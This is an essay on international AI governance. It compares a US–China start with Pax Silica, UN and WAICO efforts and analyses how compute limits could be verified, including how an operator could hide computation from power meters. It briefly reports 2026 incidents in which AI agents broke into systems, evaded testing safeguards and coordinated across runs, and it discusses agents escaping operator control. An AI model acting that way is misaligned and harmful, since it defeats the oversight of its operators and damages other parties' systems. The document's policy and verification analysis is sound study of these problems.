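Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and people have already faked the counts. In one US criminal case, prosecutors say smugglers used hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real servers to dummies, while the real ones went to China (dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*). An inspector who only read the labels would have missed the swap. Epoch AI's estimate of China's smuggled chips suggests that such tricks have worked on a large scale.

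But the bigger difference is that building a bomb requires taking material out of the civilian stock, while a forbidden training run doesn't require moving any chips. Inspectors who find 8 kg of plutonium missing have good reason to suspect a violation, but finding all 10,000 chips present only lets them work out how much computing the owner could have done, not what it did. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* makes the same comparison with enrichment plants, where inspectors can measure what the machines have produced. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an "IAEA for AI" without such measurements would copy the institution but leave out what makes it work.

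### Checking what the chips did

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), an inspector would have to confirm that the operator's declared work happened as described and met the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that nobody had a hidden data centre. The paper describes six ways to do this: security features inside chips, devices that intercept network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying.

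| Method | What it could show | State of development in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Who rented how many chips | In use, for business reasons |
| Power meter at a data centre | Roughly how hard the site is working | In use, but weak against a cheat |
| Software that recognises AI training | Whether a job looks like training | Works with cooperative operators |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Ready to set up |
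| Signed record of a training run | That the data and settings were as stated | Prototype for small tasks |
| Cryptographic check of an output | That a stated model produced it | Research protocol |
| Network gateway | What went in and out of a data centre | Detailed design, not built |
| Metering inside the chip | How many operations the chip performed | Proposed, no working prototype |

Measuring power use looks promising because every operation uses energy and a meter on the supply cable doesn't depend on the operator's software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much computation an operator could hide from a perfect meter. The difficulty is that the energy per operation depends on the numbers being multiplied, the precision of the arithmetic and the chip's voltage, and the operator controls all of these.

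Suppose an operator declares *D* operations. An honest one might need anything from *l* to *u* units of energy, and the cheapest hidden operation needs *c*. The inspector is also unsure about *s* units used for cooling and idling. The energy budget then limits hidden operations to

(*D* × (*u* − *l*) + *s*) ÷ *c*

The hidden work must also fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free.

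**Illustration 5: hiding operations from a power meter.** A data centre can perform 100 operations, and its operator declares 60. Each could legitimately use between 1 and 2 units of energy, so the inspector has to accept a total of up to 120. The operator does the declared work with 60 units and has 60 left. If hidden operations use 1 unit each, there is enough energy for 60 of them but only enough time for 40. If the hidden work uses less precise arithmetic that runs twice as fast, there is time for 80, and the operator can hide all 60.

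Now suppose the inspector reruns some of the declared work and learns that it takes between 1 and 1.1 units of energy. The spare energy and the number of hidden operations both fall to 6.

Kimpson and colleagues found a similar pattern on Nvidia's A100 chips. With power readings alone, their worst-case limit on hidden work was greater than the machine's whole declared capacity, and a schedule designed to imitate legitimate energy use hid work equal to at least 41% of that capacity. With the most added information and restrictions, the limit dropped to about 6%. They assume the declared work took place, which an inspector would have to confirm another way. A power meter is therefore useful mainly alongside other checks.

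The network gateway would instead monitor the cables into and out of a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that records a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of all the data passing through. The inspector would see only the hashes, but could later pick some and require the operator to produce the original data in a secure facility, where a separate system would rerun the work. Each side could monitor the other's equipment, so they wouldn't need to agree on a processor that both trust. That matters when one side makes the chips and the other distrusts them.

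Inspectors wouldn't have to check every record. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and they check *k* at random, they have a 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ chance of finding at least one false record. With 3,200 checks, they would have about a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsified one record in a thousand, but only about a 0.3% chance if the operator falsified one in a million. Sampling therefore suits a rule against large and sustained violations better than a rule against a single forbidden answer.

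The device would also not stop a secret training run. Cankaya and colleagues aim to prevent the results from leaving through the cables, so guards would still need to make sure that nobody carries them out or installs another cable. The design does not cover hidden data centres.

Methods for proving what a model or a training run did are at an earlier stage. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working system that signs a record of the model, data and settings used in training, but it handles only classification and regression on tables and images. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol in which an operator commits to a model's hidden weights and calculations, then answers spot checks on them. That could show that an approved model produced a particular answer, but not that the model was safe. According to *AI Researchers Must Help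 Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, methods for looking inside a model aren't yet mature enough to provide evidence that all experts would accept.

Metering inside the chip would solve more of the problem. Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, but the counters are meant for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. Tamper-resistant versions have only been proposed. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for a treaty were the least mature.

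For now, insiders may be the best way to detect violations. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes need relatively little preparation, though it is unclear how well they would work. Defectors revealed the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme when treaty members couldn't, but the first defected seventeen years after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. A large AI project employs many people whom rival companies would like to hire, so its secrets should be harder to keep than those of a closed Soviet institute.

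Ansari argues that AI hardware only has to reveal tampering, as an IAEA seal does, rather than prevent it. This is a reasonable standard, and sceptics sometimes ask more of AI checks than anyone has asked of nuclear ones. But existing tools don't meet this standard against a determined government. Under an agreement made this year, the parties could probably confirm the location and rough size of large data centres, but they couldn't confirm that China or the United States had kept a training run below an agreed limit.

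The NPT avoided much of this difficulty by exempting the countries that wrote it. Its inspectors went to Sweden and Japan, while the superpowers counted each other's missile silos by satellite. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but they can't show what is being trained there. If the United States and China wrote an AI rule that applied only to other countries, inspection would be easier, but the rule would not cover the two countries with most of the computing power.

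### What suppliers can withhold

Some countries joined the NPT because suppliers threatened to withhold reactors, fuel or loans. Suppliers of advanced chips could apply similar pressure. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) considers a system in which an international body would certify compliance, and violators would face export controls and lose access to shared computing.

Chips give a supplier less control over buyers than reactors did, because a reactor regularly needs fresh fuel, while a chip works for years without anything more from its maker. Rented computing is more like fuel, because the owner of a data centre can immediately cut off a customer that breaks a rule, and the customer is left with no hardware.

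The United States has been learning this from its own controls on China. It began restricting sales of advanced AI chips in October 2022. It now licenses some sales under conditions published in the Federal Register in January 2026, but a supplier may ship at most half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to American customers. The best chip China can buy under these licenses is Nvidia's H200. Bessent says there has been "a paucity of orders" for it from China, which is trying to build its own chips.

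Chinese companies could still rent better hardware abroad, and the US has now tried to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule, which took effect on 19 November. Exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides companies based in China or other embargoed countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is the capacity of about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

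The rule still applies after the chips are sold. A foreign data centre that already has them may need American permission if it starts serving Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters also need licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for some shipments to American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved buyers.

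So the United States can already impose conditions on third countries without China's help, much as it once did on South Korea. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. But the American rule is meant to keep computing power from China, whose foreign ministry called it "economic coercion" and promised to defend the country's interests.

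This makes it hard to copy the arrangement that grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. When the exporters met in London in 1975, the United States and the Soviet Union both sold nuclear technology and neither depended on the other for it, so they could agree on what to keep from other countries. With AI, the United States would be asking China to help enforce controls on the same chips it won't sell to China.

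China has the opposite incentives. The harder it is to buy American chips, the more reason China has to build its own. If Huawei eventually makes enough to export, countries that the United States has refused to supply will be obvious customers.

The Cold War provides a partial answer to this objection. For decades, the United States and its allies restricted sales of computers and other technology to the Soviet Union through a committee called CoCom, yet Washington and Moscow still cooperated on nuclear exports. But Moscow already had its own reactors and enriched uranium, so the American embargo did not put it at a disadvantage in the technology that the London rules covered, whereas China is at a disadvantage in chips.

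Washington could conceivably ease its controls on China in exchange for China agreeing to joint limits on sales to others. That would give Beijing a stake in the system, but the United States would lose part of its lead in computing power.

### Models that need no supplier

Even joint control of chips would not cover models that people have already copied. Someone who copies an AI model's weights has the finished product, whereas a stolen nuclear design, though valuable, still left years of work. After A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in 1975, Pakistan spent years buying parts, building a plant and enriching uranium, which gave suppliers further chances to stop it.

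A supplier can't refuse anyone access to a model whose weights are public, and the four-month lag of open-weight models leaves it little time to act first. A user would still need chips to run the model, but running a copy for a few people takes far less hardware than training it, and many of the chips are already privately owned.

American policy has moved away from trying to control model weights. The November rule removed the Biden administration's January 2025 licence requirement for exporting certain models. That requirement was never enforced, and it exempted published models anyway. Governments could still act before publication by requiring tests or pressing companies to keep particular models closed. Beijing and Washington would both have to do this, since a model published in either country would be available to everyone.

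### Fifty-five months

The United States submitted its first draft of the NPT to the Geneva committee in August 1965, and the treaty came into force about 55 months later, in March 1970. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both estimated in 2026 that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double nearly 14 times in 55 months. A system that could at first complete tasks that take a person one hour would by the end complete tasks that take about 13,000 hours, or more than six years of full-time work.

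This calculation is not a forecast, because a trend measured on tasks of minutes and hours may not continue to tasks of years. Task length also isn't a measure of danger. But the calculation shows why negotiators couldn't base a rule on the abilities of current models and expect it to fit when it took effect. By contrast, the amount of plutonium in a bomb did not change much between 1965 and 1970, and the IAEA's 25 kg figure for uranium goes back to 1980.

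People who favour starting with a hotline or incident channel reply that governments have reached warning agreements much faster. This is often true, and parts of larger treaties moved quickly too.

| What the negotiators completed | Months | Doublings at four months each |
|---|---|---|
| NPT, from first US draft to entry into force | 55 | Nearly 14 |
| Ban in Articles I and II, from Fisher's formula to text recommended in both capitals | 5 | Just over 1 |
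| Hotline, from the Cuban missile crisis to signature | 8 | 2 |
| Nuclear accident convention, from Chernobyl to entry into force | 6 | 1.5 |
| Incidents at sea agreement, from US proposal to signature | 50 | 12.5 |

Warning agreements aren't always quick. Moscow took more than two and a half years just to agree to talks on the naval agreement. The hotline and the accident convention each came soon after a scare, when governments already wanted them. The core of the NPT also took only five months once the Americans were ready to give up their NATO fleet.

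Baker and colleagues think a serious AI scare could bring rivals together just as quickly, and cite the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Seventeen days after the attacks, the UN Security Council ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism. But the Council already had the power to do this, and states had already negotiated a convention on the subject. A scare might make the United States and China willing to sign an agreement, but it wouldn't give them a way to check a training run.

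Building the tools to verify an AI limit may take longer than negotiating the treaty. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop metering inside chips, and another four years before enough chips have it, for a total of five and a half to eight years even if companies start now. Meanwhile, chip factories may spread to more countries, which would make a common standard harder to impose. Governments can fund the research and start testing network gateways before they agree on any limit. The NPT's negotiators had this advantage without planning for it, because the IAEA had already been operating for eleven years when the treaty opened for signature.

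## A US–China start compared with other starts

An AI rule would be hard to define and verify no matter who wrote it, so those difficulties are not a reason for or against having the United States and China write it first. Governments have already begun three other efforts that might lead to a rule: a club led by the United States, a United Nations process open to every country, and a new organisation led by China.

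| Start | Members | Output by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US–China agreement | 2 | A dialogue, and an incident channel not known to be open |
| Pax Silica, the US-led club | 24 by the summer, ten of which signed the San Francisco Declaration | A declaration on protecting supply chains, and plans for five working groups |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts on the panel; all 193 UN members may attend the Dialogue | A scientific report, a brief on the Hugging Face attack, a summary of one meeting |
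| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), led by China | 29 founding states | A founding agreement |

None of them has produced a limit on what anybody may build or release.

### The American club, the UN and Shanghai

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI depends on. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) counts 24 signatories after a June summit, including the European Union, Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan. On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according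 to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints the full declaration. The signatories promise to protect sensitive technologies, including software and knowledge, from theft and illicit transfer, and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that AI needs. They don't promise to test models or report incidents. This is a club-first agreement about who should get the technology, closer to the Cold War embargo on the Soviet Union than to the NPT. Even these partners did not all adopt Washington's vocabulary. A footnote explains that for some of them, "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence.

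The UN process began with the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, in which member states proposed a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that one of the panel's chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The chairs left out policy recommendations because they thought including them would politicise the panel's evidence.

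The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The United Nations describes it as bringing together all 193 member states. But the chairs counted 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, so many governments may not have used their seats. The chairs found agreement on four broad points, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

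- AI could do a great deal for development but also has wide-ranging effects that governments must weigh.
- Unequal access to computing power, data and skills determines which countries benefit.
- Governments must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, at every stage.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Governments seem unlikely to object to any of these. The next Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be harder because its chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must also get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities in time for a UN review that September. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that governments still disagree about the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance.

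China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026), as well as Brazil, Serbia and ten African states (Arab48, 2026). The organisation will have its headquarters in Shanghai and promote cooperation and "global governance" on AI. China presents WAICO as open to the world, but it began with only the states willing to join an organisation based in Shanghai.

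### Speed, coverage and enforcement

The US and China have not obviously moved faster than larger groups of countries. In November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI, and the two governments agreed on an incident channel 34 months later. The UN held the first Dialogue about 22 months after the Global Digital Compact. China turned Li's proposal into a signed agreement in a year, and Pax Silica's members produced the San Francisco Declaration 11 months after the group began.

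This comparison is somewhat unfair to the bilateral route. Washington showed little interest in it for more than a year, and the two governments had issued the Lima statement on nuclear weapons within twelve months of starting. But a two-member process stops whenever either member loses interest, while the UN process continued after the United States turned against it.

The computing shares in the next table cover the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and come from the UN panel's report, as Tanner and colleagues summarise it. The other entries are judgements.

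| Start | Computing power it could cover | How it could enforce a rule | Who would probably stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China agreement | About 90% | Each can retaliate against the other, and both can press third countries | Countries that want frontier models of their own |
| Pax Silica | About 75%, plus the partners' share | Withholding chips and the machines that make them | China, Russia and their closest partners |
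| United Nations | All of it, in principle | Very little without the Security Council, where both powers have vetoes | The United States, on its present policy |
| WAICO | About 15%, plus the other members' share | Withholding Chinese models and aid | The United States and most of its allies |

Pax Silica has the strongest means of enforcement, because its members include the United States, home of the leading chip designer, Nvidia, and the Netherlands, home of the chip equipment maker ASML. Taiwan, where TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, is not a member but has endorsed the club's principles in a separate statement. But the club can restrain Chinese developers only by making their work more expensive, and its members have not used their position to demand safety rules from one another.

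### The case for starting with two

Fewer governments can reject a text when only two are negotiating it. If each government independently had a 90% chance of accepting a text, two would both accept it 81% of the time, and ten would all accept it 35% of the time. But real governments don't decide independently, and those that dislike a text can usually stay out. Ten states signed in San Francisco and 29 in Shanghai, so the number of governments is not much of an obstacle when a text requires little of them. It would matter more if the text required companies to do something expensive.

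The better argument for starting with the United States and China is that a rule without them would miss most of what it was meant to cover. The treaty banning nuclear weapons has more than 70 members, none of which has nuclear weapons. If the other 191 UN members agreed to limit the training of dangerous AI models, the effect would be similar, because American and Chinese companies train nearly all the models the limit would target.

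Two governments can also discuss things in private that they wouldn't raise in front of others. An official might admit to one foreign counterpart that a laboratory had lost control of its AI agents, but would be more careful in front of delegates from a hundred countries and several technology companies. The naval agreement of 1972 came out of such private talks. It also gave other navies a tested text to copy, as the US–China pledge on commercial hacking did for the G20.

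Some middle powers want the United States and China to agree. On 21 September 2026, shortly before Donald Trump received Xi in Washington, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the leaders' call for control of frontier AI. Stubb told Politico that both China and the United States would benefit from some kind of guardrails, according to SBS News' *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져*. He would prefer a UN body like the IAEA, but is open to other options so that nobody rejects the idea just because it is in the UN system. Støre would like the G7 and the G20, which Britain will chair after the United States, to take up the subject because he considers them more focused than the UN.

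### Objections from outside

Governments that had no say in a rule may refuse it. According to a UN press release, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (EIN Presswire, 2026), countries with advanced AI industries already shape the rules through bilateral agreements and other means, while the countries most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, objected in a headline that "AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly". China's foreign ministry made a similar complaint about the San Francisco Declaration, saying that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings (VOA, 2026). By that standard, a deal between Washington and Beijing would be more exclusive than any of the alternatives.

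The nuclear record suggests that who writes a rule matters less than what it requires of other countries. More than sixty states signed the NPT on its first day, although two powers had drafted most of it. India refused mainly because the terms gave it a lower status than the nuclear powers. A US–China agreement that bound both countries equally would avoid that grievance.

A US–China start could still neglect what other countries want. In the UN's consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with computing power, skills and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. Neither the US nor China has much reason to include capacity-building in a bilateral text. The NPT's equivalent is the duty to share civilian nuclear technology. Mexico and others had to fight for that duty in the 1960s, and they could do so because the text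 went to a committee before anyone signed it. A US–China text would need a similar stage at which other governments could change it.

European leaders worry more about depending on the United States and China for technology. At a summit in Paris in December, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, complained that both had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year. Eight European companies, including Airbus, Siemens and ASML, launched a coalition at the summit to reduce that dependence, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). ASML already owns about 11% of Mistral, the French AI developer.

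A two-power deal could make this dependence worse, depending on the rule. If training large models required a licence, issued on terms that suited OpenAI and DeepSeek, Mistral might be unable to train them, whereas a duty to report accidents wouldn't stop it from training anything. Europe would have some defence against such a licensing scheme, because every leading chip factory needs ASML's most advanced machines and no other company makes them. France and the Netherlands are already resisting a bill in the US Congress that would further restrict ASML's business in China.

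Another objection is that a bilateral deal depends on relations between two leaders. VOA, citing Reuters, says that the two governments have so far relied largely on direct contact between senior officials to discuss AI incidents. Biden's dialogue lapsed when he left office. Trump's could lapse too, or either leader could suspend it during a quarrel over Taiwan. Routine notices between duty staff might survive such a quarrel, as they have between Washington and Moscow, but the United States and China would first have to set up an office and agree on what it must send.

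The bilateral talks may also draw attention away from wider ones. The treasury secretary handles AI talks with Beijing, while an adviser from the White House science office spoke for the United States at the UN Dialogue in Geneva. This difference in seniority is weak evidence, since Trump's dislike of global AI rules would probably have kept senior officials away from Geneva anyway. The UN's arrangements are a bigger risk to its process. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which participants pointed out that the UN panel has a three-year mandate, but the General Assembly has authorised only one more Dialogue. Some participants thought Geneva had given developing countries their first real chance to shape the rules, while others found the discussion there abstract.

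India, a middle power, has shown its preferences mainly through what it has joined. It signed the San Francisco Declaration, which places it among the "trusted" technology partners (Free Press Journal's *India Enters 10-Nation AI Security Alliance Led By US* (2026)), but it doesn't appear to have taken an official position on a US–China start. After decades outside the NPT and years of asking to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it probably sees an advantage in joining such groups early.

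The UAE wants governments to regulate the effects of AI more than the technology itself, according to WAM's *On behalf of UAE President, Omar Sultan Al Olama participates* (2026). That position would be hard to combine with a limit on training, but it fits quite well with a duty to report incidents.

### A duty to report serious AI incidents

Incident reporting is a useful test because several groups of governments already want it. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel, and in June the G7 leaders discussed sharing information about incidents. The leaders' call in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". The details of the following example are invented.

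**Illustration 6: from two members to thirty.** Suppose Washington and Beijing agree that when either government learns that an AI system run from its territory has broken into a computer in the other country, it must tell the other government within 24 hours. The report gives the time of the break-in, the type of system, the computers it reached, whether it is still running and how to block it, but not the model's weights or design.

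This text would have covered neither of the best-known incidents of 2026 unless the agents had also entered Chinese systems. One was at Hugging Face, an American company, and the other was an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health data portal. The text would not have required Washington to tell Beijing about either incident, or to tell Australia about the portal breach.

The two governments might therefore want a broader definition, perhaps one that covered any system that had escaped its operator's control and could reach the other country. They could start from EU law, which already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents and defines these by their results, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU definition would miss an agent that escaped and did no damage. A definition based on escape would cover it,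 but would also produce many more reports, most of them American if the pattern of 2026 continued. If American companies had ten such incidents a year and Chinese companies two, Washington would send ten reports and receive two, and some officials would question what the United States gained from the exchange.

The disagreement over "super intelligence" shouldn't cause a delay. The San Francisco signatories resolved it with one footnote, and China and the United States could do the same.

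The next step is open accession, which would let any country join if it named an office that answers day and night and required its own companies to report incidents to that office. **The bilateral route seems most likely to stall at this step**, because the founders would already have what they wanted from each other, and each new member would add to the risk of leaks. If each recipient had an independent 1% chance of leaking a sensitive report, the chance of a leak would rise from 1% with two members, where a report has one recipient, to about 25% with thirty, where it has 29 (1 − 0.99²⁹).

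A tiered system would reduce the problem by giving the technical details at once only to the countries at risk, and a summary later to the others. The founders also have a reason to admit countries with large data centres. An AI agent could attack China from a rented data centre in Malaysia, and neither power would know unless Malaysia had a duty to report it. On this reasoning, the founders would admit a dozen such countries and then lose interest in admitting others, so Kenya, which signed the leaders' call, would have to wait.

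If thirty countries did join, they would need a secretariat, because linking each pair directly would take 435 lines (30 × 29 ÷ 2), while linking each country to a secretariat would take only thirty. The secretariat would have to be neutral, which rules out Pax Silica, run from the State Department, and probably WAICO in Shanghai. The UN is the obvious candidate. Kazakhstan is a less obvious option, but it has joined Pax Silica, helped found WAICO and signed the leaders' call, and it already hosts an IAEA store of reactor fuel.

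New members would gain warnings they can't get now. The UAE, for example, plans to use AI agents in half of its government's operations within two years, so it would want to know about a fault in a foreign model its ministries used. Members with few experts would also need help to understand a report and act on it. If the founders offered only the duty, they would repeat the mistake of the 2007 invitation to join the INF Treaty.

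### The same duty, starting at the UN

A UN start would put these steps in a different order. Membership would be open from the beginning, and the secretariat would exist before the rule. The text would probably include help for developing countries, since so many governments put that first. The panel could also help with the definition. On 21 September, about ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack, it published a brief describing how the agents evaded testing safeguards and coordinated across separate runs. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* summarises the brief.

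That is reasonably fast for a scientific body, but a warning service would have to work in hours. The panel would also have to protect its reputation if it judged incidents that embarrassed particular governments. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. It would be safer to let the panel study incidents afterwards and give the reporting line to someone else.

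| | US–China start | UN start |
|---|---|---|
| First text | Possible within months if both want it | Unlikely before the review of September 2027 |
| Incidents covered at first | Break-ins by either country's systems into the other | Any that a member reports |
| Help for weaker members | Only if the founders later offer it | Probably in the first draft |
| Most likely to stall | When other countries ask to join | When American and Chinese companies have to report |

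The UN could move faster after a serious accident, as governments did after Chernobyl, though they had IAEA guidelines to start from. So far, the attack on Hugging Face has led 22 leaders to sign a statement, which is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The two largest AI powers, the United States and China, were not among the signatories at its launch, and neither were Britain and France.

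A UN duty to report AI incidents would suffer less from the absence of the United States and China than a UN limit on training would, because the victims of an incident can report it too. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in before OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. Australia could report what an American agent had done to its health data portal whether or not the United States took part. Members would still learn about attacks, though late and without knowing how the system worked. But nobody outside the laboratory is likely to see a violation of a training limit.

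### Whether the routes can run together

Governments are already using several routes at once. Australia, Singapore and the UAE signed both the San Francisco Declaration and the leaders' call. South Korea belongs to the American club and will help chair the next UN Dialogue. The United States signed the declaration with its partners four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and the signing didn't prevent their talks.

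Pax Silica and WAICO are the hardest to combine, because Pax Silica is meant to reduce dependence on hostile suppliers and WAICO would put an AI organisation in China. Kazakhstan belongs to both, which is easy while neither requires much of its members. It might have to choose if Pax Silica's members refused chips to countries that used Chinese models, or if WAICO adopted technical standards that excluded American ones.

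The San Francisco Declaration could also hinder incident reporting. Its signatories promised to guard against the unauthorised transfer of sensitive software and knowledge, and a useful incident report might explain a weakness in a model. A Japanese or South Korean official could reasonably hesitate before sending such a report to an office with Chinese members. Governments could fix this with an explicit exemption for safety reports, but they would have to write it before an emergency.

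The bilateral and UN routes could complement each other on incident reporting if they divided the work. Washington and Beijing could open their line and test it while the UN panel worked on a definition and other governments used the May Dialogue to say what they needed. Britain could then bring a common text to the G20, as Støre hopes. The two powers would have to publish their text and leave room for changes. If they kept the definition secret, other countries could not adopt it, and the line would serve only the United States and China.
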